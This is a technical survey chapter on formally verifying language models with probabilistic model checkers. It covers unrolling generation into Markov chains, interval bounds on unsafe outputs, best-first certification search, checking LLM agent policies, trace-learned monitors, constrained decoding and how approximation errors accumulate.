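Learning an automaton has little benefit when a language model can produce fewer than 100 strings, because a program can follow every permitted token from the prompt and multiply the probabilities along the way. Iturbide and colleagues computed the probabilities this way for Qwen3-4B with the recommended settings, up to a length of four. The model gave negative numbers a probability of exactly zero when asked for a number between −1 and 1, and it wrote a number with a decimal point 22% of the time when asked for a positive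 integer.

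## Unrolling text generation into a Markov chain and checking it

Iturbide and colleagues could follow every permitted token because their decoding settings left only a few at each step. Without such settings, a program must omit most continuations. Gross and colleagues' tool, LLMCHECKER, builds a tree of only the most likely continuations of one prompt, up to a fixed length, and passes it to Storm as a Markov chain.

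### Building the tree

1. **Fix the prompt and the decoding settings.** The prompt is the initial state.
2. **Run the network and keep the likeliest tokens.** LLMCHECKER takes tokens in order of probability until together they reach a share α of the total, or until it has k of them.
3. **Add a state for each kept token.** The transition to it has the probability that the network gave the token. The remaining probability goes to a sink, an extra state that the chain never leaves.
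4. **Repeat from every new state** until the text ends or has L new tokens.
5. **Label the states** with a rule that decides, for instance, which texts are unsafe.
6. **Run the checker.**

Suppose that after a prompt a network gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, "no" 0.25, and all other tokens a total of 0.05. It then ends the reply with probability 0.9 after "yes" and 0.8 after "no". If we keep only "yes", "no" and these endings, the chain contains two finished replies, "yes" with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and "no" with 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. The remaining 0.17 goes to the sink.

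Earlier extraction methods had to decide which prefixes could share a state, and most of their errors came from that decision. Unrolling avoids it by giving each prefix its own state. The resulting tree is a finite part of the exact Markov chain whose states are whole contexts, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability that the network generates that text. However, the tree covers only one prompt, one temperature and L tokens.

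The tree also has no loops, so the checker can work backwards from the last tokens to the prompt in a single pass. This avoids the convergence problem that PRISM and Storm have on chains with loops. If the label depends only on the finished text, the pass only adds up the probabilities of the labelled texts, and a few lines of code could replace the checker. PCTL is more useful when the property concerns what happens during generation.

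### Sizes and times

Gross and colleagues first measured how concentrated language models' predictions are. On 153 user-written prompts, the Gemma models assigned more than 90% of the probability, on average, to the three most likely tokens. For Llama 2, reaching that share took more tokens. They then unrolled text generation by several models into Markov chains, starting from short openings such as "The player won because". The table shows some of these runs.

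| Language model | Property | α | k | L | States | Building the tree | Storm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | text leans male | 0.8 | 15 | 5 | 255,085 | 6.4 h | 7.0 h | 0.0365 |
| Llama 2 7B | text leans male | 0.8 | 15 | 5 | 188,108 | 5.3 h | 3.9 h | 0.0003 |
| Gemma 2B | text leans male | 0.8 | 15 | 5 | 16,913 | 44 min | 55 s | 0.0020 |
| BERT | text leans male | 0.8 | 15 | 5 | 11 | 2 s | under 1 s | 0.0000 |
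| Gemma 7B | text copies the opening of *Lolita* | 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 1,823 | 138 s | 1 s | 0.3300 |
| Gemma 2B | text copies the opening of *Lolita* | 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 1,843 | 92 s | 1 s | 0.0600 |
| Llama 2 7B | text stays easy to read throughout | 0.6 | 3 | 10 | 20,953 | 30 min | 91 s | 0.0000 |

Checking Mistral-7B for the opposite property, that the text leans female, again took more than 13 hours and required a chain of about 260,000 states to cover just five tokens of text.

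The hours Storm took look avoidable. A backward pass should take time proportional to the number of states, but Llama 2's chain had 6.6 times as many states as that of another model, Genstruct-7B, and took Storm 54 times as long. The input format is the likely cause. LLMCHECKER describes the tree in PRISM's modelling language, and if every state has its own command, Storm may have to compare each state with each command. Both checkers can also read a plain list of transitions, which avoids these comparisons.

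### How much probability the tree keeps

After the first step, at least a share α of the probability is still in the tree. Each of the kept states then passes on at least a share α of its own probability, which leaves α² after two steps and α^L after L steps. Some numbers:

- With α = 0.8 and five tokens, the tree is sure to keep only 33%.
- With α = 0.9 and twenty tokens, it is sure to keep 12%.
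- To keep 99% over a hundred tokens, α must be the hundredth root of 0.99, or about 0.9999.

The tree may keep more than this, because the last token taken usually takes the total past α and texts that end early lose nothing further. It can also keep less. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) point out in *Refusal Is Not Robustness* that the bound fails if, in any state, the limit of k tokens stops the selection before it reaches α.

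The limit mattered in one of Gross and colleagues' tests, in which they unrolled Gemma 2B for two tokens with α = 0.9. Raising the limit from 9 tokens per step to 32,000 increased the number of states from 499 to 9,637 and the result from 0.004 to 0.005. Llama 2's predictions are more spread out, so a limit of 15 probably took effect often, which makes even the 33% uncertain.

Raising α makes the tree larger very quickly. Three tokens per step give 243 texts of five tokens but about 3.5 billion of twenty.

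Discarding unlikely tokens loses nothing if the system in use discards them too. For example, nucleus sampling with p = 0.8 drops the least likely tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. A tree with α = 0.8, the same rescaling and a k large enough not to exclude further tokens would represent that system without loss. Gross and colleagues do not rescale, because they want the network's unmodified probabilities.

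### What a result of zero means

Gross and colleagues write that a reachability probability of zero can verify that a model shows no bias in the bounded process. A zero means only that none of the texts kept in the tree shows bias, and the sink may hold any number of texts that do.

BERT's eleven states are an extreme case. They are the initial state plus two for each of the five steps, so the tree kept one token at each step and contains a single text. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that BERT produced nothing useful from this opening. Each token reached the 0.8 threshold, so the text has a probability of at least 0.33. If its probability is only 0.33, the network could write text that leans male up to 67% of the time, and the checker would still return zero.

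In the readability check on Llama 2, the sink apparently counts as a failure, since the text must stay readable at every step. After ten steps at α = 0.6, only 0.6% of the probability is guaranteed to remain outside the sink, so the result may be zero because almost all the probability went into it.

The same gap weakens comparisons between models. Gross and colleagues conclude from results of 0.33 for Gemma 7B and 0.06 for Gemma 2B that the larger model reproduces *Lolita* more closely. But with α = 0.9 over five tokens, up to 41% of the smaller model's probability may be in the sink even if the limit on k never took effect, so its true figure could be as high as 0.47.

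### An interval that contains the true probability

Spieker and colleagues, the same three researchers, turned this weakness into a guarantee by keeping account of the diverted probability. Their extraction keeps every token with a probability of at least 0.5%, stops following a text once its total probability falls below 0.0001, and stops after 20 tokens. Their theorem concerns any property that depends on the finished text:

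checked value ≤ true probability ≤ checked value + diverted probability.

The proof divides the network's possible texts into those the chain keeps to the end and those it diverts. A kept text has the same probability in the chain as in the network, so the checked value, which counts only kept texts with the property, cannot be too high. A diverted text may or may not have had the property. The upper bound assumes that all diverted texts would have had it and adds their total probability to the checked value. In the small example, the probability that the reply is "yes" therefore lies between 0.63 and 0.63 + 0.17 = 0.80.

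Some diverted texts can never become valid results. Spieker and colleagues send texts that break the output format to a separate sink. No continuation can repair these texts, so their probability does not belong in the upper end.

In practice, one checks the property twice, as with the "unknown" state of an unfinished PDFA, using `P=? [ F "unsafe" ]` and `P=? [ F ("unsafe" | "sink") ]`. A requirement of "at most 0.01" holds if the second result is at most 0.01 and fails if the first is above 0.01. Otherwise the check is inconclusive. The requirement can therefore be confirmed on a tree only if less than 1% of the probability goes to the sink. Over five tokens, α must be about 0.998 to guarantee that.

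### Manufacturing plans

Spieker and colleagues applied the method to the network that plans how to manufacture parts. It is a small GPT-2 with four layers and a vocabulary of 53 tokens, and its developers released eight versions trained on 1% to 70% of the data. Spieker and colleagues built a chain for each combination of test part and version, 37,554 in total, and PRISM completed all 262,878 checks. The table gives the probability that the network writes a complete plan, averaged over the test parts.

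| Training data | Plans fully correct | Checked value | Diverted for low probability | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.8% | 0.128 | 0.863 | 0.128 to 0.991 |
| 5% | 96.1% | 0.629 | 0.371 | 0.629 to 1 |
| 10% | 99.7% | 0.845 | 0.155 | 0.845 to 1 |
| 15% | 100% | 0.907 | 0.093 | 0.907 to 1 |
| 30% | 100% | 0.949 | 0.051 | 0.949 to 1 |
| 70% | 100% | 0.974 | 0.026 | 0.974 to 1 |

The accuracy figures come from greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most likely token. They do not distinguish the last three versions, although the version trained on 15% of the data has more than three times as much probability outside the chain as the one trained on 70%. A system that samples its tokens will sometimes write plans that are outside the chain. Those plans may still be correct, since the interval for every version trained on at least 5% of the data reaches 1.

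Greedy decoding can hide differences in safety in the same way. Kapoor and colleagues found that four language models all refused harmful requests when decoded greedily, but their probabilities of producing a harmful continuation differed by two orders of magnitude.

The chains averaged 18 states at 70% for the well-trained versions, compared with 934 for the poorly trained one. Unrolling works best on a network that is almost certain of each token. For a poorly trained network, where a firm answer is most wanted, the interval is so wide that it excludes almost nothing.

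Lowering the thresholds reduced the diverted probability only slightly. When Spieker and colleagues cut the token threshold for the 70% version from 0.5% to 0.01% on 200 parts, it fell from 2.5% to 1.9%. Lowering the limit for whole texts to one in a million did not remove the rest. They call this remainder irreducible and attribute it to valid alternative plans that are each very unlikely. But the chain never followed those plans to the end, so it cannot show that they are valid. Because there are only 53 tokens, a program could keep all of them at each step for at least part of the tree.

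The chains can also predict how well repeated sampling works. If one sample meets the requirement with probability p, at least one of N independent samples does so with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For the version trained on 1% of the data, ten samples at a temperature of 0.5 almost always include a plan whose operations are in the right order. At a temperature of 1, the probability that ten samples include such a plan is 52%. Software can check the order and select that plan.

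### A violation that never appears in the chain

By manufacturing convention, a plan must start with one operation that shapes the part, continue with any operations that remove material, and finish with any surface treatments. PRISM calculated a zero probability of a misordered plan on every test part, for every version of the model trained on at least 10% of the data.

Spieker and colleagues warn that this zero does not prove that the network never writes a misordered plan, because the check covers only the plans that the chain kept. The true probability cannot be lower than the checked value, so the checked value is a safe estimate for a desirable property but can understate the risk of a violation. A positive result would still prove that the network can write a misordered plan.

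The upper end of the interval still applies. A misordered plan that the chain did not keep must be in the diverted part, so its probability is at most 2.6% on average for the 70% version and at most 15.5% for the 10% version. These limits are useful, but neither is low enough for a requirement of "at most 0.01" on average.

When violations are possible, Spieker and colleagues extract the most probable one by giving each transition with probability p the length −log p. Adding these lengths corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the shortest path to a violation is the most probable, and Dijkstra's algorithm finds it. For the 1% version, the program ran this search on the part with the highest probability of a misordered plan. The most probable such plan began with grinding, a finishing operation, before the part had been shaped. It had a probability of 0.0035, and greedy decoding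 would never have produced it.

### Molecules

The second case study used the molecule-writing network, a GPT-2 model with 87 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens. Spieker and colleagues kept the same thresholds and unrolled the network from 200 short beginnings. The chains had 13,150 states on average and 37,397 at most. Building a chain took 485 seconds on a laptop and checking it took 43 seconds, so here running the network took most of the time.

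For 90 of the beginnings, the chain contained at least one chemically valid molecule. In these chains, complete strings had an average probability of 0.248 and valid molecules 0.084, so about two thirds of the probability of complete strings belonged to invalid ones. Spieker and colleagues conclude that the network consistently assigns high probability to meaningless strings.

The chains support a weaker conclusion. Three quarters of the probability never reached a complete string, and under the theorem, any of it that did not break the format could belong to valid molecules. So the true probability of a valid molecule lies between 0.084 and about 0.84 on average. Likewise, the result shows only that no valid molecule from the other 110 beginnings remained after the cuts, although Spieker and colleagues write that none "is ever produced" from them.

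They attribute most of this gap to the 20-token limit and expect that a higher limit would reduce it. But in their results, texts cut off at 20 tokens made up only 1.8% of the probability on average. Most of the missing probability must have gone to the sinks for unlikely tokens and broken formats, and a higher limit would not recover it.

### Refining the tree where it loses most

A lower threshold enlarges the tree everywhere, even where the added branches carry little probability. Spieker and colleagues instead refine a finished tree selectively. Their program ranks the pruned branches by the probability that the network reaches the cut and then takes that branch. It restores the top five, unrolls them, and runs PRISM again. It stops when the diverted probability falls to 0.001 or when it reaches the maximum number of rounds.

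They tried five rounds on 50 parts per version. The median diverted probability fell from 0.048 to 0.035 for the 30% version, from 0.027 to 0.021 for the 70% version, and only from 0.929 to 0.919 for the 1% version. No version's median came near the target. Restoring 25 branches makes little difference when the lost probability is spread over thousands.

### Searching the likeliest prefixes first

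The ranking can also guide the search from the beginning. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) always expands the prefix with the highest probability, wherever it is in the tree. A user-supplied rule classifies each finished reply as satisfying or violating. The lower bound is the total probability of the satisfying replies found so far, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of the violating ones. Both bounds are valid after every step, so the user can stop at any time. Otherwise, the search stops when no unexamined text has a probability above a chosen tolerance.

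In the worked example, a user asks for a command that lists files, and the rule forbids commands that delete files or change permissions. The tolerance is 0.08. The first run of the network gives `ls` a probability of 0.60, `echo` 0.15 and the delete command `rm` 0.12, with the rest spread over less likely options. After eight runs, the program has found allowed replies with probabilities of 0.30, 0.18 and 0.10 and a forbidden one with 0.09. The probability that the reply obeys the rule is therefore between 0.58 and 0.91.

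Later text cannot make a forbidden command acceptable, so the program can reject a reply as soon as such a command appears. With this change it needs only five runs, and the upper bound drops to 0.83.

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other search order reaches a given tolerance with fewer runs of the network. A text is never more probable than any of its prefixes, so to reach the tolerance, any method must expand every unfinished prefix whose probability is above the tolerance. Their method expands only those prefixes.

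The proof also limits the number of runs the search needs. Prefixes of the same length are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and fewer than 1/ε of them can exceed a tolerance of ε. For replies of up to L tokens, the search therefore needs fewer than L/ε runs. This bound grows linearly with L, while a tree with a fixed number of branches per step grows exponentially.

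A search that needs few runs can still produce a wide interval. Suppose a network always assigns probability 1/2 to each of two tokens. After ten tokens, every text has a probability of 1/1,024, which is below a tolerance of 0.001. The search therefore stops after 1,023 runs, and if no reply has ended by then, the interval is still 0 to 1.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested whether five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters would leak private e-mail addresses, write insecure code or write toxic text. They used 300 deliberately hard prompts per task, so the results do not describe ordinary use. A prompt counted as safe if the check established that the model would obey the rule at least 90% of the time, as risky if it established that the model would not, and as undecided if it established neither.

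E-mail addresses were the easiest case because the replies had at most 16 tokens and only a few were likely. The search took 15 to 26 runs per prompt, and the average interval was at most 0.043 wide for every model. For toxic text of up to 32 tokens, the search classified 281 of the 300 prompts as risky for Gemma 3 12B and left 18 undecided. Code was harder, and the table shows how the tolerance affected the results for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters.

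| Tolerance | Runs per prompt | Average width of interval | Prompts left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 0.393 | 176 |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 0.247 | 143 |
| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 0.153 | 99 |

Each tenfold reduction in the tolerance required five to six times as many runs. Even in the last row, a third of the prompts remain undecided, although the code was limited to 32 tokens and the requirement was far looser than "at most 0.01".

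Proving a model risky is often easier than proving it safe, because a few likely violations are enough to show risk, while showing safety requires accounting for nearly all the probability. Wadhwa and colleagues also tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning is too long to unroll, so they sampled it and computed the interval only for the answer that followed. One model's reasoning led to a decision to refuse in 301 samples, but the program could certify only one of the answers that followed as safe. This is because a refusal can be worded in many ways, each too unlikely for the search to examine.

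The intervals hold for a temperature of 1, and replies cut off at the length limit count as complete. A property that holds for the first 32 tokens may fail after that.

### When a lower bound is enough

For some questions, the lower end of the interval is enough. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, ask how likely a language model is to reproduce a passage from its training data almost word for word. For a 50-token passage and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion texts differ from the original in at most two tokens, too many to check one by one.

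Their program keeps only the 20 most likely prefixes at each length. At the end, it adds up the probabilities of the texts that are close enough to the original. This takes about as much computation as sampling 20 texts, however many branches the full tree would have. The method works because a memorised passage makes a few continuations very likely, and those tend to stay among the top 20.

Near-copies can add as much probability as the exact copy. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, a Llama model with 13 billion parameters wrote the exact continuation with probability 0.143. Two slightly different versions had probabilities of 0.148 and 0.067, for a total of at least 0.358.

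Cooper and colleagues assume that the system samples only from its 40 most likely tokens. The probabilities they add up are exact for that system. But the program does not track the prefixes it drops, so a low result does not rule out that the model has memorised the passage.

### Faster checking

Once the chain exists, a graphics processor can speed up the check. In *Tensor Probabilistic Model Checking of Finite-Horizon Markov Chains*, Li, Guo and colleagues present Tessa, a tool for checking properties with a step limit. It stores the probability of every state in one large array and updates the whole array at each step, without writing out the full table of transitions. On each of three standard benchmarks, Tessa was more than 100 times faster on the largest instance that any competing tool could solve.

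Those benchmarks describe several components that change at once, such as queues filling up, so each state has many possible successors. In a tree of continuations, by contrast, each state has a few successors and only one predecessor. Li and colleagues acknowledge that existing tools already handle such sparse chains well and usually need less memory than Tessa. They did not test Tessa on language models. It would not shorten the 485 seconds spent building a molecule chain, because that time went into extraction, before checking began. It may be more useful for extracted models that merge prefixes, where many states lead to many others.

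## Checking transformers whose states are given in advance

The extraction methods described so far must either determine which prefixes share a state or keep every prefix separate, which produces a huge tree. Verification is easier when the states come from outside the network, for example from a description of the environment it acts in.

### A language model that chooses actions

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) checks language models that control an agent, such as a taxi on a grid. It models the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which lists the states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each possible next state after each action. The construction has four steps.

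1. Insert the current state into a fixed prompt that explains the task and requests one action.
2. Run the language model and convert its reply into an action. If the reply contains no valid action, use a default.
3. Add the states to which this action can lead, with the probabilities from the MDP.
4. Repeat for every new state, then pass the resulting Markov chain to Storm.

The program can treat a network with billions of parameters as a table from states to actions, and it records the action for every state the agent can reach. The chain contains the language model's actual choices, so the program does not need to merge states or estimate the chain's fidelity to the model.

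One of the environments is a frozen lake, a grid of 16 squares with four holes and a goal in the far corner. The agent moves in the chosen direction a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side. Gross and colleagues tested five small open models and, for comparison, policies trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives the probability of each failure, with the number of reachable states in brackets.

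| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls into the water | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 (6) | 0.98 (17) | timed out |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 (11) | 0.97 (17) | 0.15 (691) |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (48) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (94) |
| Mistral 7B | 1 (11) | 0 (4) | 0 (48) |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 (252) | 0.18 (14) | 0 (130) |

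On the lake, four of the language models did little better than an agent that picks directions at random, which would fall in 98.6% of the time. Mistral's agent has zero probability of falling in, but it can reach only four squares, so it never reaches the goal, which is at least six moves from the start. Its state and transition counts are exactly those of an agent that always answers "up" and slides along the top row forever. A better property would require the agent to reach the goal without falling in first, which PCTL can express with its "until" operator.

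The taxi results need careful interpretation too. For each language model, the taxi's chain has as many transitions as states, so it is a single path, and one simulated run would have given the same answer. DeepSeek-R1's zero also depends on two replies that contained no valid action, which the program replaced with its default.

Running the language model takes most of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which generates long reasoning before it answers, took more than four hours for the 17 states of the lake.

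These verdicts are exact only under certain conditions. The prompt contains the current state and no history, so the method does not cover an agent that remembers its earlier steps. Adding the history to the state would bring back the tree of prefixes. The wording of the prompt and the rule for reading replies are part of the checked policy, and changing either requires rebuilding the chain. Gross and colleagues also fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt always gets the same reply. With token probabilities, which their software did not provide, they could have checked a policy that samples its actions. The MDP must also describe the real environment correctly, as with the controllers that Carr and colleagues extracted.

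A checker can sometimes verify a requirement without running the language model, by computing the highest probability of failure over every possible policy. If that probability is low enough, the requirement holds whatever the language model does. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, mentions systems that treat the language model as a source of arbitrary choices this way. This approach proves nothing on the lake, because an agent that always chose "left" would be certain to fall in eventually.

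Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, uses a language model only to write a policy. The language model reads the MDP and the property and writes out the weights of a small network as numbers. Storm then checks the network, and if the property fails, the language model receives the computed probability and edits the weights. Two large language models wrote policies for three environments, and all 18 runs reached the best possible probability on the first attempt. In a separate test with a fuel-reserve requirement, editing one network to match a set of optimal actions raised its accuracy to 98.4% but made it violate the requirement. One round of feedback from the checker fixed the violation. The guarantee covers the small network and does not depend on the language model being reliable.

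### Chains learned from an agent's records

An agent that browses the web or repairs software usually comes without an MDP, so several groups learn a Markov chain from logs of what the agent did. The chain's transition probabilities are therefore estimated rather than known.

*ProbGuard* describes each moment by a few yes-or-no facts chosen by experts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. It counts how often the agent moves from one combination of facts to another, then uses PRISM to compute the probability of staying safe from the current state. If that probability falls below a threshold, it warns or stops the agent. In tests with a household agent, warnings cut the share of unsafe runs from 41% to 14%, but the share of completed tasks also fell, from 59% to 48%.

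A theorem bounds the error of the computed probability, given enough logged runs. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, the researchers calculate that they would need 185 to about 100,000 runs, depending on the domain and the type of guarantee. They used 30 per scenario, so the bound does not apply to the chains they tested. Even if it did, an error of 0.1 would be far too large for a requirement of "at most 0.01". The theorem also assumes that the chosen facts contain everything that affects the next step.

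With so few runs, the treatment of unseen transitions matters a lot. *ProbGuard* normally adds one to the count of every transition that the experts consider possible. If the agent has visited a state three times, and one of three possible transitions is unsafe but never occurred, the unsafe transition gets a probability of 1/6 in the chain. Without the added counts, the probability would be zero, and we can learn little about the agent from either figure.

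The driving experiments show how far such estimates can be from a verdict. The longest warning before a violation was 38.66 seconds, but at that threshold the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe run. At the threshold with no false alarms, the longest warning was 15.84 seconds. (The driving software was not a language model.)

Other methods choose the states differently. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use Alergia, an algorithm that merges similar branches in a tree of runs, so two moments with the same visible action can remain separate states. Dong and colleagues took a similar approach for recurrent networks. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* clusters the steps into states and rejects the resulting chain if knowing the previous state as well as the current one improves the prediction of the next. On seven sets of controlled traces, the fitted chains predicted the probability of success in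 a given number of steps with an error of at most about 0.05. The study leaves tests on raw logs from real agent benchmarks to future work.

*Automata from Agent Traces* merges all moments that follow the same action. A single automaton built from the logs of four language models could perfectly replay all four models' runs. The researchers conclude that its structure comes more from the tools and tasks than from the language model, so a property of that structure can hardly distinguish a careful model from a reckless one. The method also deletes any transition seen only once, unless it is the only way out of its state. This removes noise, but if an agent deleted a database once in a thousand runs, the automaton would lose that transition too.

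### Transformers written as programs

C-RASP is a small programming language designed to express what transformers can compute. A program is a list of rules, which the computer evaluates at every position of a string. Some rules count how often a condition has been true so far, and others give a yes or a no. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, give a program for balanced brackets with four rules:

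- L is the number of opening brackets so far.
- R is the number of closing brackets so far.
- V is true if L < R.
- D is true if V has never been true and L = R.

The program accepts a string if D is true at the last position. On "[]][" it works as follows.

| Symbol | L | R | V | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [ | 1 | 0 | no | no |
| ] | 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| ] | 1 | 2 | yes | no |
| [ | 2 | 2 | no | no |

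The two counts are equal at the end, but the third symbol closes a bracket that was never opened, so the program rejects the string.

Here the state is the current values of the counters. They can grow without limit, so no DFA can replace the program, but a checker can still analyze them with arithmetic. Jiang and colleagues translate C-RASP into Lustre, a language for embedded control software in which each variable is a stream of values. A counter becomes a variable equal to its own previous value plus 1 or 0. They use the checker Kind2 to prove that a condition holds at every position of every input. To test whether one program accepts only strings that another accepts, they run both on the same input and check that the second accepts whenever the first does. If this fails, Kind2 returns a string that the first accepts and the second rejects.

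A successful proof covers strings of every length, which no PAC test can do. However, even the question of whether a C-RASP program accepts any nontrivial string is undecidable, so some checks never finish.

Jiang and colleagues tried two tasks on 18 languages, with a limit of 300 seconds. They found a smaller program equivalent to a given one for 15 languages, and a program that fits labelled examples and provably stays within a given specification for 11. Proofs improved the result for balanced brackets. A program learned from examples alone misclassified one of 200 test strings, whereas repeated checking against a correct program led to an exact one in about 70 seconds. This checking requires someone to have already written a correct program.

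None of these programs came from a transformer. The search starts with a program, makes random changes and mostly keeps those that reduce the errors on labelled strings. C-RASP is relevant to transformers because it seems to match what they learn. For example, it cannot express Parity, which transformers struggle to learn. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls the theory built on C-RASP the most predictive account of when transformers trained on short strings also succeed on longer ones. This evidence concerns transformers as a class, so a proof about a C-RASP program does not establish anything about a particular trained network.

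*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) partly closes this gap by recovering short programs in a related language from small transformers trained on formal problems. Anyone who checked such a program would still have to show that it matches the transformer, the same fidelity problem as with an extracted automaton.

### Rebuilding part of a transformer so that a solver can check it

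In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) changes a trained transformer until a solver can handle one part of it. This part, called a circuit, closes a quotation with the right mark, single or double.

Ordinary attention is hard for solvers because it multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. Normalisation, which rescales the vectors between layers, adds division and square roots. Somani therefore trained a network the size of the smallest GPT-2 with piecewise-linear attention weights and activation functions, and removed the normalisation by further training. These changes raised the loss on web text from 3.13 to 3.21. Somani then replaced two attention heads with short programs that select positions by fixed rules, and adjusted only the parameters attached to those programs.

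The final circuit has three connections and uses one of the two programs. Somani proved four properties of it for 1,280 listed prompts:

- It chooses the same mark as a reference program.
- Irrelevant changes to the text do not alter its choice.
- Removing any one connection changes the choice on some prompts.
- The choice stays the same if every number in the circuit's final vector changes by up to 0.01.

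Running the circuit on all the prompts could establish the first, as Somani acknowledges, but the last needs a proof because it covers infinitely many vectors.

Somani states that the result applies only to the rebuilt circuit on these prompts, and the solver found a failure on an input outside the list. The full network can also choose the mark without this circuit. With both replaced heads switched off, it still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts.

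Finding an exact circuit without rebuilding the attention heads was harder. For quotation marks, the circuits from two earlier attempts were each exact on 256 new prompts, but the 17-connection circuit from the last attempt missed one of 512. For a similar task with brackets, the circuit was exact only when it kept all 144 heads. Direct proofs worked on a network with about 8,000 parameters, which is far smaller than a current language model.

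### Forcing the output to fit an automaton

Constrained decoding guarantees a property by preventing the network from breaking it. An automaton for the permitted format reads the text as the network writes it. Before each token, the software sets to zero the probability of every token that would make a valid ending impossible, and rescales the rest. Tokens can contain several characters, so the software must work out which tokens the automaton can read from each state. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) notes that current tools do this exactly and efficiently.

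The states belong to the automaton, so the guarantee doesn't depend on what happens inside the network. Every finished reply fits the format, whatever the prompt, temperature or network. But a reply may not finish, because a length limit can cut it off or top-k sampling can leave no permitted token, as happened with GPT-2 in the experiments of Iturbide and colleagues.

The guarantee covers only form, because the automaton checks which symbols follow which and has no access to the facts or the user's intent. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) gives as examples a valid database query for the wrong information and a well-formed data record that is false.

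The mask can even make the content worse. Suppose a network begins its reply with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time, and then keeps to the format in 1% of cases after A and always after B. About 8% of the valid replies it writes without the mask begin with A, but the mask raises this to 90%, because the software removes invalid tokens at each step without accounting for how likely the network was to reach a valid ending. Grammar-aligned decoding methods try to correct this. Because of the shift, a chain built from the unmasked network also gives the wrong probabilities for the masked one.

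Letting the network reason freely before the constraint begins can help, but *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) points out that this is impossible when the format applies from the first token.

Some requirements that seem to concern meaning can be enforced through rules about form. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026) uses one automaton to keep a robot's commands well formed and a separate constraint on whole actions to enforce goals, preconditions and order, such as walking to an object before grabbing it. *AGDecode* (2026) also enforces rules that depend on context, and notes that such methods are slower and more complex than checking syntax. These methods enforce only the rules that someone has written down. For instance, a mask that blocks the delete command `rm` still permits `find . -delete`, which also deletes files.

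## Working out what a verdict says about the transformer itself

When PRISM or Storm returns a probability of 0.055 for an extracted chain, the transformer's own probability may be higher or lower. The possible gap depends on how closely the chain matches the transformer at each step and on how many steps the property covers.

### How small errors add up over a text

Suppose that after every prefix, the model's next-token distribution is within ε of the transformer's in total variation distance. Now let the transformer and the model each write a text using shared random numbers. Their distributions overlap in at least 1 − ε of the probability, so we can arrange the draws so that both pick the same token with probability at least 1 − ε, as long as their texts have matched so far. They then write the same L tokens with probability at least (1 − ε)^L. A property of the text can turn out differently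 only if the texts differ, so its two probabilities differ by at most

1 − (1 − ε)^L ≤ Lε.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove this bound for Markov chains in general and show that no smaller bound holds in every case. In their worst case, one system never fails and the other fails with probability ε at each step. An extraction that drops a rare unsafe token produces this situation.

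With ε = 0.001 and L = 500, the bound is 0.39, so the true probability could be as high as 0.39 even if the verdict is zero. A bound that loose is useless for a rare harm. Keeping the total error below 0.001 over 500 tokens requires an ε of about 0.000002. Weiss and colleagues extracted PDFAs with much larger tolerances, 0.05 and 0.1 for each symbol's probability.

The bound Lε is too pessimistic for texts that end early, because an error matters only until the text ends. The expected number of steps can therefore replace L. In the four-state chain from the background section, raising the probability of moving from neutral to the unsafe end from 0.01 to 0.02, and lowering the probability of moving to the safe end by the same amount, raised the risk of an unsafe ending from 0.055 to 0.10. A run enters neutral with probability 0.9 and then spends five steps there on average, so the expected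 number of visits is 4.5. Each visit adds 0.01 to the risk, which accounts for the full increase of 0.045.

When texts are long, much smaller errors at each step can add up to a large error in the result. Suppose a generator ends its text safely with probability 0.001 at each step, ends it unsafely with the same probability, and otherwise continues. Its texts average 500 steps, and half of them end unsafely. If the extracted chain has 0.0005 for the unsafe ending and 0.0015 for the safe one, the checker returns 0.25 instead of 0.5, although each of these probabilities is off by only 0.0005.

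Nobody can measure ε after every possible prefix, but an average is enough. For each text the transformer writes, the total is the sum over tokens of the distance between the transformer's distribution and the model's. The average total over many texts estimates an upper limit on the model's error for every property of the text at once. If the average is 0.02, a verdict of 0.005 means that the true probability is at most about 0.025 for prompts like those in the sample. The method requires the transformer's token probabilities and a model that predicts tokens, such as a PDFA.

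### What merged states hide

Suppose one state of the extracted model contains both harmless prefixes, after which the next step is never unsafe, and risky prefixes, after which it is unsafe with probability 0.1. If harmless prefixes are nine times as common in the data, the estimated probability of an unsafe next step from that state is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. A limit of 0.01 on that step then appears to hold, but the true probability is 0.1 for any prompt that always leads to a risky prefix. More data with the same mix of prefixes would still give an estimate of 0.01.

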